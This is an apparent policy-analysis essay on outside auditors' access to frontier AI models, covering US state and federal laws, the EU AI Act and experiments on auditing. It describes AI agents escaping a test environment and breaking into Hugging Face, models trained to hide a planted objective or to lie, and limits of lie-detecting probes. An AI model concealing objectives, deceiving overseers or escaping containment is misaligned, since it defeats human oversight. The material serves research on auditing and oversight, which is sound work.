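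The security argument for withholding details of training data is weaker but has some merit. Researchers have manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 corrupted examples to its training set, so a precise list of sources could help a saboteur. A summary by type, language and size would be much less useful. The risk of theft is a good reason to secure the weights of unreleased models, and perhaps to limit what is said about those models in public, but a confidential briefing to a regulator would add little to that risk.

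Copyright litigation gives developers a motive to hide the sources of their training data. Anthropic settled a single case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. This motive may help explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta scored in the bottom half of the index even though they gave away their models' weights. Fear of competition alone doesn't explain this well, because the weights are among the most valuable things a developer has, although a company could give away one model and still want to protect how it builds the next. But fear of lawsuits is a poor justification for secrecy, because a company that hides its sources to avoid being sued is withholding the evidence that would show whether it broke the law. Copyright litigation also gives no reason to withhold information about energy use, test results or incidents.

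Privacy is a good reason for not publishing people's conversations with a chatbot, which can include medical details and business secrets. But the index's indicators concern only totals, such as how much people use the model and in which countries, and an anonymised dataset that sorts requests into categories. Some developers have already published such statistics, yet usage was among the most opaque topics. Privacy can't explain why a company would withhold a total. It also seems a weak reason for withholding the logs that Casar requested, since they would mostly record what OpenAI's own agents did, though the company might need to remove stolen credentials or Hugging Face's data before releasing them.

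Developers also withhold the conditions of their tests, and none of the four reasons explains this well. ARI found that only Meta gave enough detail for outsiders to verify its results, and that companies routinely left out how they had worded the questions or set up the model. Developers can reasonably withhold test questions and prompts that draw out instructions for a weapon, but not the number of attempts each model had.

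Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, an article about the 2025 index, concludes that disclosure depends on how much each company cares about it rather than on industry-wide incentives. The index's results only partly support this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain nothing from a high one. If so, incentives matter a good deal, and appeals to individual companies will achieve less than requirements that apply to all of them.

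### How companies enforce secrecy

Trade-secret law, which kept COMPAS's weights from Loomis, also binds the people who work for AI developers. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The second condition encourages companies to write broad confidentiality rules. The Act protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime or other breach of the law to a government official or a lawyer. It does not similarly protect an employee who tells an outside researcher about something dangerous but legal.

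Confidentiality agreements restrict sharing information, and non-disparagement agreements also restrict criticism. OpenAI's use of both became a public controversy in 2024. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a commentary from that year, discusses the dispute alongside the dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and an open letter calling for a way for employees to act if a frontier developer was endangering safety. Companies can also control what current staff publish. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving OpenAI. Contracts can restrict outside evaluators too, for instance by letting the company redact their reports.

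In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October. Its sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

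OpenAI says that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) quotes a company statement referring to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three researchers had published. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

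*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, gives a separate explanation for each of them. Korbak had to communicate closely with METR to do his job, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation. He has also said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to access an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

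The two sides disagree most clearly about whether the rules were settled. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes them as still developing. Dated copies of the policies and of what Korbak sent to METR would do much to settle this in his case, but OpenAI has not published them. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished legitimate cooperation or a serious breach that the three left out of their letter. Employers sometimes have good reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence is not strong evidence for either version.

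The letter also warns that the dismissals have made other employees afraid to speak and might become a pretext for giving outside evaluators less access. Its writers have an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But contracts do not entirely remove the worry, because evaluators often need employees to tell them which logs exist and which tests gave odd results, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell them less.

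## What access laws and agreed standards can compel

A company that admits outside assessors by contract can decline to renew the contract, so several governments have turned to legislation. Most American laws passed so far impose disclosure duties, which require a developer to write an account of something and publish it or send it to an official. The developer decides what to write, subject to any rules on false statements, and usually nobody compares the account with the underlying files. An access mandate requires the developer to let someone else examine its records or models.

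### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's database of AI laws includes an unofficial copy, *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

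When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe each redaction, give a reason where it can, and keep the redacted text for five years. However, the provision on redactions does not include a procedure for officials to demand that text.

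SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only in-house, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index largely misses. About every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office runs a confidential channel for these summaries and for incident reports, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The summaries and reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office receives a summary rather than the full assessment, and a developer that has not done an assessment has no summary to send.

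An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this date would give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties.

SB 53's incident reporting requirement might have helped Representative Casar, who could not get OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face break-in. But *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the break-in did not trigger the requirement, because the law defines "critical safety incident" too narrowly. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act uses the same four categories of incident as SB 53 but drops some of the conditions.

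| Event | California SB 53 | Proposed FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights without permission | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | Counts |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Counts | Counts |
| The developer loses control of a model | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | Counts |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Counts only outside a test designed to elicit deception, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same conditions |
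| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |

Unless the damage was enormous, a break-in that injured nobody could fall under SB 53 only through the category for deception. Whether the agents' behaviour met that description is debatable. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but a test of hacking skill may not be one. OpenAI would also have to accept that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the escape would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term.

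SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. The definition in its whistleblower protections, which FindLaw reproduces, includes unauthorised access to model weights that damages only property, while the definition used for company reporting does not. An employee could therefore report a critical safety incident that the company had no duty to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds little on access. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of three state laws, reports that the act has the same size thresholds as California's law, sets a shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and requires no outside audit. The legislature had originally passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was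 dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

### Illinois gives access to an auditor, but not to the state

In early July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a large developer to hire an auditor every year and give it all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the Act makes the developer publish. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer can insist that auditors work on its premises and can restrict what they copy or write down.

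The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Even if they ask to see the report, the developer only has to show them a version with redactions. The auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, may therefore learn a good deal that the state does not.

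The audit covers compliance, which largely means whether the company has kept to its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. The Act also leaves unclear what counts as "materials". Policies, test results and incident logs clearly qualify when they bear on compliance, but the Act does not mention interviews with staff or experiments on a running model. An auditor could argue that the wording includes them, but a developer could reply that checking compliance does not require them, and neither reading will be tested until the audits begin.

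### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) settles this by naming "materials, records, personnel, systems" among the things a developer must open. The bill divides developers by size, measured over the previous 36 months:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.
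- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would also need continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation, or IVO, which a new official in the Department of Commerce would license.

Besides checking compliance, an IVO would decide whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill explicitly includes risks from models used only inside the company. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce official and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules on the IVO, and the report would have to describe any material limit on access. The official and the Attorney General could obtain the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request.

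These powers would come close to what Casar needed. If an IVO used incident logs in its assessment, federal officials could ask for them. Casar could not demand them, because the bill gives that right to the executive branch and exempts assessment materials from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get a redacted version, and officials could have a redaction reviewed if they thought it too broad.

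The provisions on the simpler compliance audit are less consistent. One passage gives federal officials access to the audit report only in redacted form, but another requires a developer that redacts a published document to send the Commerce official the unredacted copy. Unless Congress resolves this conflict, it is unclear whether the government would see the whole audit.

The bill also calls for a judgment that IVOs may not be able to make with access alone. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO could read every internal document and still have no reliable way to estimate the probability that a model will evade control. But the bill requires an IVO to report limits on its ability to assess the framework's adequacy, so it could state that the evidence doesn't support an estimate.

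None of this is law yet. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In late November Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal.

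If the bill passes, it will also replace much of the state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The largest developers would then face a stronger assessment in place of the Illinois audit. But Congress could keep the clause that overrides state laws and weaken the rest of the bill.

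### The EU's power to examine a model

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest access mandate now in force. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to the model, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

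The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Officials and experts must protect any confidential information they receive, including trade secrets.

The EU AI Act does not list weights or activations among the things the Commission may request, though "other suitable technical means" could reasonably include an interface for inspecting them. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own research might be outside the Act during the months when outsiders know least about the model. American law is less advanced on access, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both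 cover internal use more clearly.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers day-to-day evaluation by outsiders. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined at the time, but the Code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches early but finds nobody qualified. They also commit to giving evaluators appropriate access, information and time.

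### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code allows "appropriate" to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", without specifying what access each requires. They propose a level of access for each phrase.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
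| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Even AL1 can give an evaluator more than a customer gets. The developer can provide a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or switch off the filters that block dangerous answers, so that evaluators can measure what the model can do without these safeguards. A customer's account may also limit queries so tightly that an evaluator's results are not statistically meaningful.

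The levels would make agreements easier to compare, but Charnock and his co-authors inferred the mapping themselves and expect it to change over time. Because the Code accepts any of the three standards as appropriate, a developer could argue that black-box access satisfies the Code for a major new model. The table could be used to criticize that choice, but not to prove a breach. The Commission could prevent this argument by stating which level it expects for each kind of release.

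Because each level combines access and information, the three levels also leave out some useful arrangements. For instance, an evaluator checking whether test questions leaked into the training data might need full training records but no access to activations. The more detailed classification behind the levels does treat model access, information and time separately.

### Four levels of assurance

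Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how reliable their conclusions are rather than by how much access the auditor had. At the lower of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor verifies more independently and examines the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, governance and internal use of models.

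AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for frontier AI. The companies closest to the state of the art are asked to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

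That would be a considerable achievement, but it concerns deception by the company, not by its model. In the earlier sum, perfect assurance would remove the withheld answers (D − P) for the auditor but leave most of the unknown ones (T − D).

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. Brundage and his co-authors propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Illinois requires an audit only once a year. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the proposal, because it would require an IVO to issue a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding was no longer valid.

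### Leaks, and how to look without copying

Goyal and colleagues describe a continuing struggle between auditors, who seek more access, and companies, which resist to protect trade secrets and private information. The companies' worry has some basis. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can sometimes calculate features of its design, such as the width of its layers, and one who studies the safety filters learns how to get past them. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But Goyal and colleagues also note that ordinary API access lets people extract training data or copy a model's abilities, so developers already accept some of these risks from paying customers.

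Secure rooms are the simplest way to protect the developer. Auditors read documents on its premises, under escort and without making copies, as the Illinois law allows. But if auditors can't take notes, they may struggle to support their conclusions later. A sensible rule would let them leave their notes in a locked archive on site.

A clean team is a small group within the auditing organisation that sees the most sensitive material and passes only its conclusions to colleagues. Companies also use clean teams when considering a merger with a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, with part of the team working on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, though auditors would need to check the summariser.

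Remote execution allows white-box tests without moving the weights. The evaluator writes a test program, and the developer runs it on the machines that hold the model and returns only the results. The developer can inspect the program first and limit the size of its output to prevent anyone from smuggling out the weights. The evaluator, in turn, may worry that the developer might alter the program or run it on a different model. A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that can certify which program it ran, helps address this concern. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves require every party to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

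Cryptography can also show which model answered a question. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights:

c = H(w)

where w is the full set of weights and H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Finding a second set of weights with the same code is practically impossible, so the developer cannot change models later without changing c. When the evaluator sends an input x and receives an answer y, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

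there is a w for which H(w) = c and f(w, x) = y

Here f is the calculation that produces the answer, with any random choices fixed in advance. The evaluator can verify the proof without learning anything else about w. If customers' answers come with proofs that match the same fingerprint, the evaluator also knows that customers are getting the model that passed the test.

Such proofs take far more computing than the answers themselves, but an evaluator would not need one for every answer. Suppose a developer secretly substitutes a safer model for a share q of the test questions. If the evaluator demands proofs for m randomly chosen answers, after the developer has committed to all of them, the chance of catching at least one substitution is about

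1 − (1 − q)^m

If a developer substitutes 5 per cent of its answers and 60 answers are checked at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is about 95 per cent. A developer that substituted only one answer in a thousand would probably escape detection, so the method works best against widespread cheating. The proof also shows only that a particular network produced a particular answer, not why.

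### Cost, expertise and box-ticking

The security measures take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues accept that some developers lack people experienced in running them. They suggest a single liaison for each evaluation and standard terms, so that the parties don't have to negotiate each visit from scratch. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing rules. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses these objections by limiting continuous assessment to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, which are unlikely to find the cost of an audit a serious burden.

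A shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify under the Illinois law at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety specialists may lack audit experience or independence. Illinois gave companies until 2028 to prepare. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline for hiring an IVO would not start until a licensed IVO had spare capacity, and licensed IVOs could subcontract specialised work. These are reasonable ways to phase in a mandate, but they would also let a shortage of auditors postpone it.

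Box-ticking seems the most serious of these objections, because auditors could do exactly what a law requires and still learn very little. A developer that wrote its own framework and hired its own auditor could comply with Illinois's law by making a vague promise and proving that it kept it. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger and propose letting auditors set their own criteria, having a separate body supervise them, and finding ways to pay them that do not depend on the companies they audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, which adopts parts of this proposal, the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks and could revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would also make IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing a licence would be their main incentive to verify models carefully.

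### Which hidden facts each law would reach

The laws differ in which facts they cover and who gets to see them. An auditor in Illinois might read a file that the state never sees, and a federal official might read one that is not made public. The table assumes that the authorities use their powers fully and that the FRONTIER Act passes as introduced. The table's last two rows contain facts that a developer cannot hand over because it does not have them. Requiring more tests could fill some gaps of this kind, but not these two.

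| Hidden fact | California and New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Not reached | Auditor, only if needed to check compliance | Licensed assessor, if reasonably necessary | Commission can request access to the model; the form is unsettled |
| Training data and methods | Not reached | Auditor, only if needed to check compliance | Licensed assessor, where relevant to catastrophic risk | Public gets a summary of the data; Commission can ask for more |
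| Full test results and conditions | Public gets summaries | Auditor | Licensed assessor, and federal officials on request | Commission on request |
| Risks from models used only in-house | California gets confidential summaries | Auditor, and the state gets summaries | Licensed assessor and federal officials | Uncertain if the model never reaches the market |
| An escape from a test environment that injures nobody | Usually not reached in California | No general duty to report; auditor may see the records | Probably reported to federal officials within 72 hours | Reported if it causes other serious harm; otherwise only on request |
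| Whether the model would deceive its operators in an untested situation | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
| Which internal procedure produces a given behaviour, in most cases | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |

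## Experiments that vary how much an auditor can see

Laws and voluntary standards differ in how much access they give auditors, and most arguments about them rest on the assumption that an auditor who sees more will find more. Casper and colleagues were the first to state this view in full, in 2024, when outside audits of the leading private models were, as far as the public knew, mostly black-box.

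They object to black-box audits partly because the number of possible inputs is huge. A black-box auditor also cannot separate a model from the filters around it, so a safe answer may come from a dangerous model behind a good filter. The auditor's choice of questions can bias the result too. White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output and use those calculations to guide the search, whereas a black-box auditor has to try inputs and see what happens.

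Casper and colleagues drew these points from earlier research on particular techniques. To measure how much access helps auditors, researchers need a system with a fault they already know about and auditors who can see different amounts of that system. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the game that most later work builds on and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

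The auditors examined a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, it put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. These habits all came from a single hidden motivation, which The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* identifies as reward-model sycophancy. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training, much as human raters do, and its scores can contain systematic mistakes. A model with this motivation gives the answers it expects the reward model to score highly, even when the score is mistaken or the answer doesn't help the user. The auditors had to find this motivation, which was less obvious than a habit like adding chocolate.

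Marks and colleagues planted the behaviour by training their model on documents that describe it. They also trained the model to conceal its objective, so asking it directly was unlikely to work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later used the same method of planting.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that failed had only API access. This fits what Casper and colleagues predicted, but four teams is a small sample. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as less skill or bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team.

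The game also doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because auditors received the weights and training data together. They need specialized tools to make use of weights, but not to search training data. An auditor who can search the documents used to plant an objective has a good chance of finding it described there, but a real developer's files may contain nothing so explicit.

In July 2025, Anthropic returned to this question with AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts. It often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. The rate rose to 42 per cent when many agents worked in parallel and another step combined their findings. Both the interpretability tools and a program for searching the training data by meaning were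 key to winning. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

In 2026 Anthropic tried again with a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without the target's training data. According to The Decoder, they succeeded in 12 per cent of runs. White-box access can therefore make up for missing training data in this game, but not reliably.

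### Exchanging access for data or computing

A developer that refuses to reveal a model's activations might still let an auditor send many more queries. Goyal and colleagues tested whether the extra queries would make up for the lack of access to activations.

They begin by choosing something for the auditor to find out and a score for how well the auditor does. A probe, in this case a small neural network, then plays the part of the auditor. It learns from examples for which the researchers know the right answer, and they test it on others. They train it repeatedly with different amounts of three resources: access to the model (ℓ), the number of queries (n) and the number of adjustable parameters in the probe (p), which represents computing. For each combination they look for the best result:

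V(ℓ, n, p) = the best score that any probe design achieved with those resources

Combinations with the same V form a level curve. If a curve joins a point with high access and few queries to one with low access and many queries, the auditor can substitute one for the other. If more access never leads to a better curve, it doesn't help with that task.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level adds the numerical score or the word probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels add the activations of the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer closest to the output and moving towards the input. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times, changing the data and the random starting point of the probe.

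| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must decide | How large is the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the answer to this query, or to a different one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
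| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Most useful resource | Queries and computing | Access | Access, but mainly one layer |

The classifiers are tiny, with five numerical inputs and 865 parameters each, calculated from the layer sizes in the paper. The biggest probe is more than 200 times the size of the classifier it audits, whereas a probe of a frontier model would be smaller than the model. The fairness and manipulation results are therefore most useful for showing why access matters in one kind of audit and not in another.

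### Why fairness needed so little access

The fairness gap is a difference between two averages:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Goyal and colleagues penalised the gap in some training runs and rewarded it in others, which produced classifiers with a wide range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

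This is expected, because the gap is in the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees. The auditor's main problem is having too few of them. When an auditor compares two averages, the random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 queries give about a fifth of the error of 4. The figures on overturned denials in the nH Predict case were the same kind of evidence.

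### Catching a developer who swaps answers

The second experiment supposes that the developer is dishonest. For example, an auditor might ask whether a lending model would approve a particular applicant. If the model would refuse, the developer could run it on a similar applicant whom it would approve and send back that answer, which is a real output of the model but for the wrong input.

To make the swaps hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute from a pool of 2,000 inputs. The substitute had to reverse the model's prediction, resemble the original input and produce a similar level of confidence. When they didn't match confidence, the substitutes were mostly borderline cases, and a probe with access to the model's numerical score detected almost all of them.

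The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or how many queries it had, because a "yes" alone doesn't show which input produced it.

Averaged over all amounts of data and computing, the numerical score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still carried details of the input that later layers had discarded. An auditor who receives that layer's activations can compare them with the query she sent. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

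Nothing could replace access here, but it did not make detection reliable. The average was about 0.69 with every layer visible, though this includes tests with one query per model, where all the probes were close to guessing. An auditor with the weights would do much better without any probe, because she could run the model on her own query and compare the answers. The cryptographic proofs described earlier would also expose the swap, since each proof ties an answer to a particular input. The obstacle to detecting this kind of fraud is therefore secrecy, and overcoming it does not require understanding the network.

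### Detecting lies in language models

The third experiment used four open-weight language models and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection that labels each reply as honest or a lie. The user asks whether a simple statement is true, for instance that Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction, which the probe never receives, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. Each model has about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,500 transcripts, and no statement appears in both training and testing.

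The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five layers further in | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model comes from one layer. The paper's introduction calls it the "first hidden layer", meaning the first that an auditor reaches when moving inwards from the output. It lies 97 per cent of the way through the network, at layer 78 of 80 in Llama and Qwen, 60 of 62 in Gemma and 39 of 40 in Mistral. In the manipulation experiment, however, the layer nearest the input also made a substantial difference.

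On average, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations did slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer might reasonably conclude that it could satisfy a lie-detection audit by exposing one layer and keeping the rest private.

The models varied too much for that to be a safe rule. With a small probe and 3,000 transcripts, the reply text alone gave 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, and complete access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which deeper layers kept helping noticeably. A regulator who based an access requirement on Gemma would have required too little access to Mistral.

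The experiment may also exaggerate the advantage of activations, because its black-box auditor is weak. The probe receives the text as a compressed count of words and word fragments, without their order. It cannot check whether Bishkek is a city, as a person with an encyclopedia or another language model could. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are lower bounds, since another method might do better with the same resources. But the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. A better method for reading text could shrink the apparent value of access, while a better method for reading activations could increase it.

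### Kinds of lie that the probe had not seen

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining them, on other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench:

- A user says that they intend harm and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model falsely denies knowing.
- A similar user asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions.
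- The model claims to have a character trait opposite to the one it normally says it has. In some of these cases an instruction tells it to lie.

With full access and all the data, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the others. Among those others, Llama's probe did best on the false claims about character, where its AUROC fell by 0.18. On the altered multiple-choice answers it scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

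Extra resources sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes did best with word probabilities, and their scores fell modestly as they gained access to hidden layers. Increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every access level that included activations, although it helped for some models and kinds of lie. Larger probes scored slightly higher, by 0.03 on average.

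The probe probably learned something specific to its training examples. The models wrote the lies in those examples while processing an instruction to deceive, and a trace of that instruction may remain in their activations. A probe that detects this trace would score almost perfectly in the original test and fail when a model lies for another reason. This would also explain why the probe did relatively well on the claims about character, where such instructions also occur.

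An auditor who saw only the 0.99 would have no warning of this. Even with full access to the activations, she would not know what her probe was detecting. More disclosure would not help her find out, so this part of the oversight gap comes from mechanistic opacity.

### Automated auditors with different tools

A human team that has learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. They made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. The behaviours included flattering users, opposing AI regulation when a specific law came up, and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

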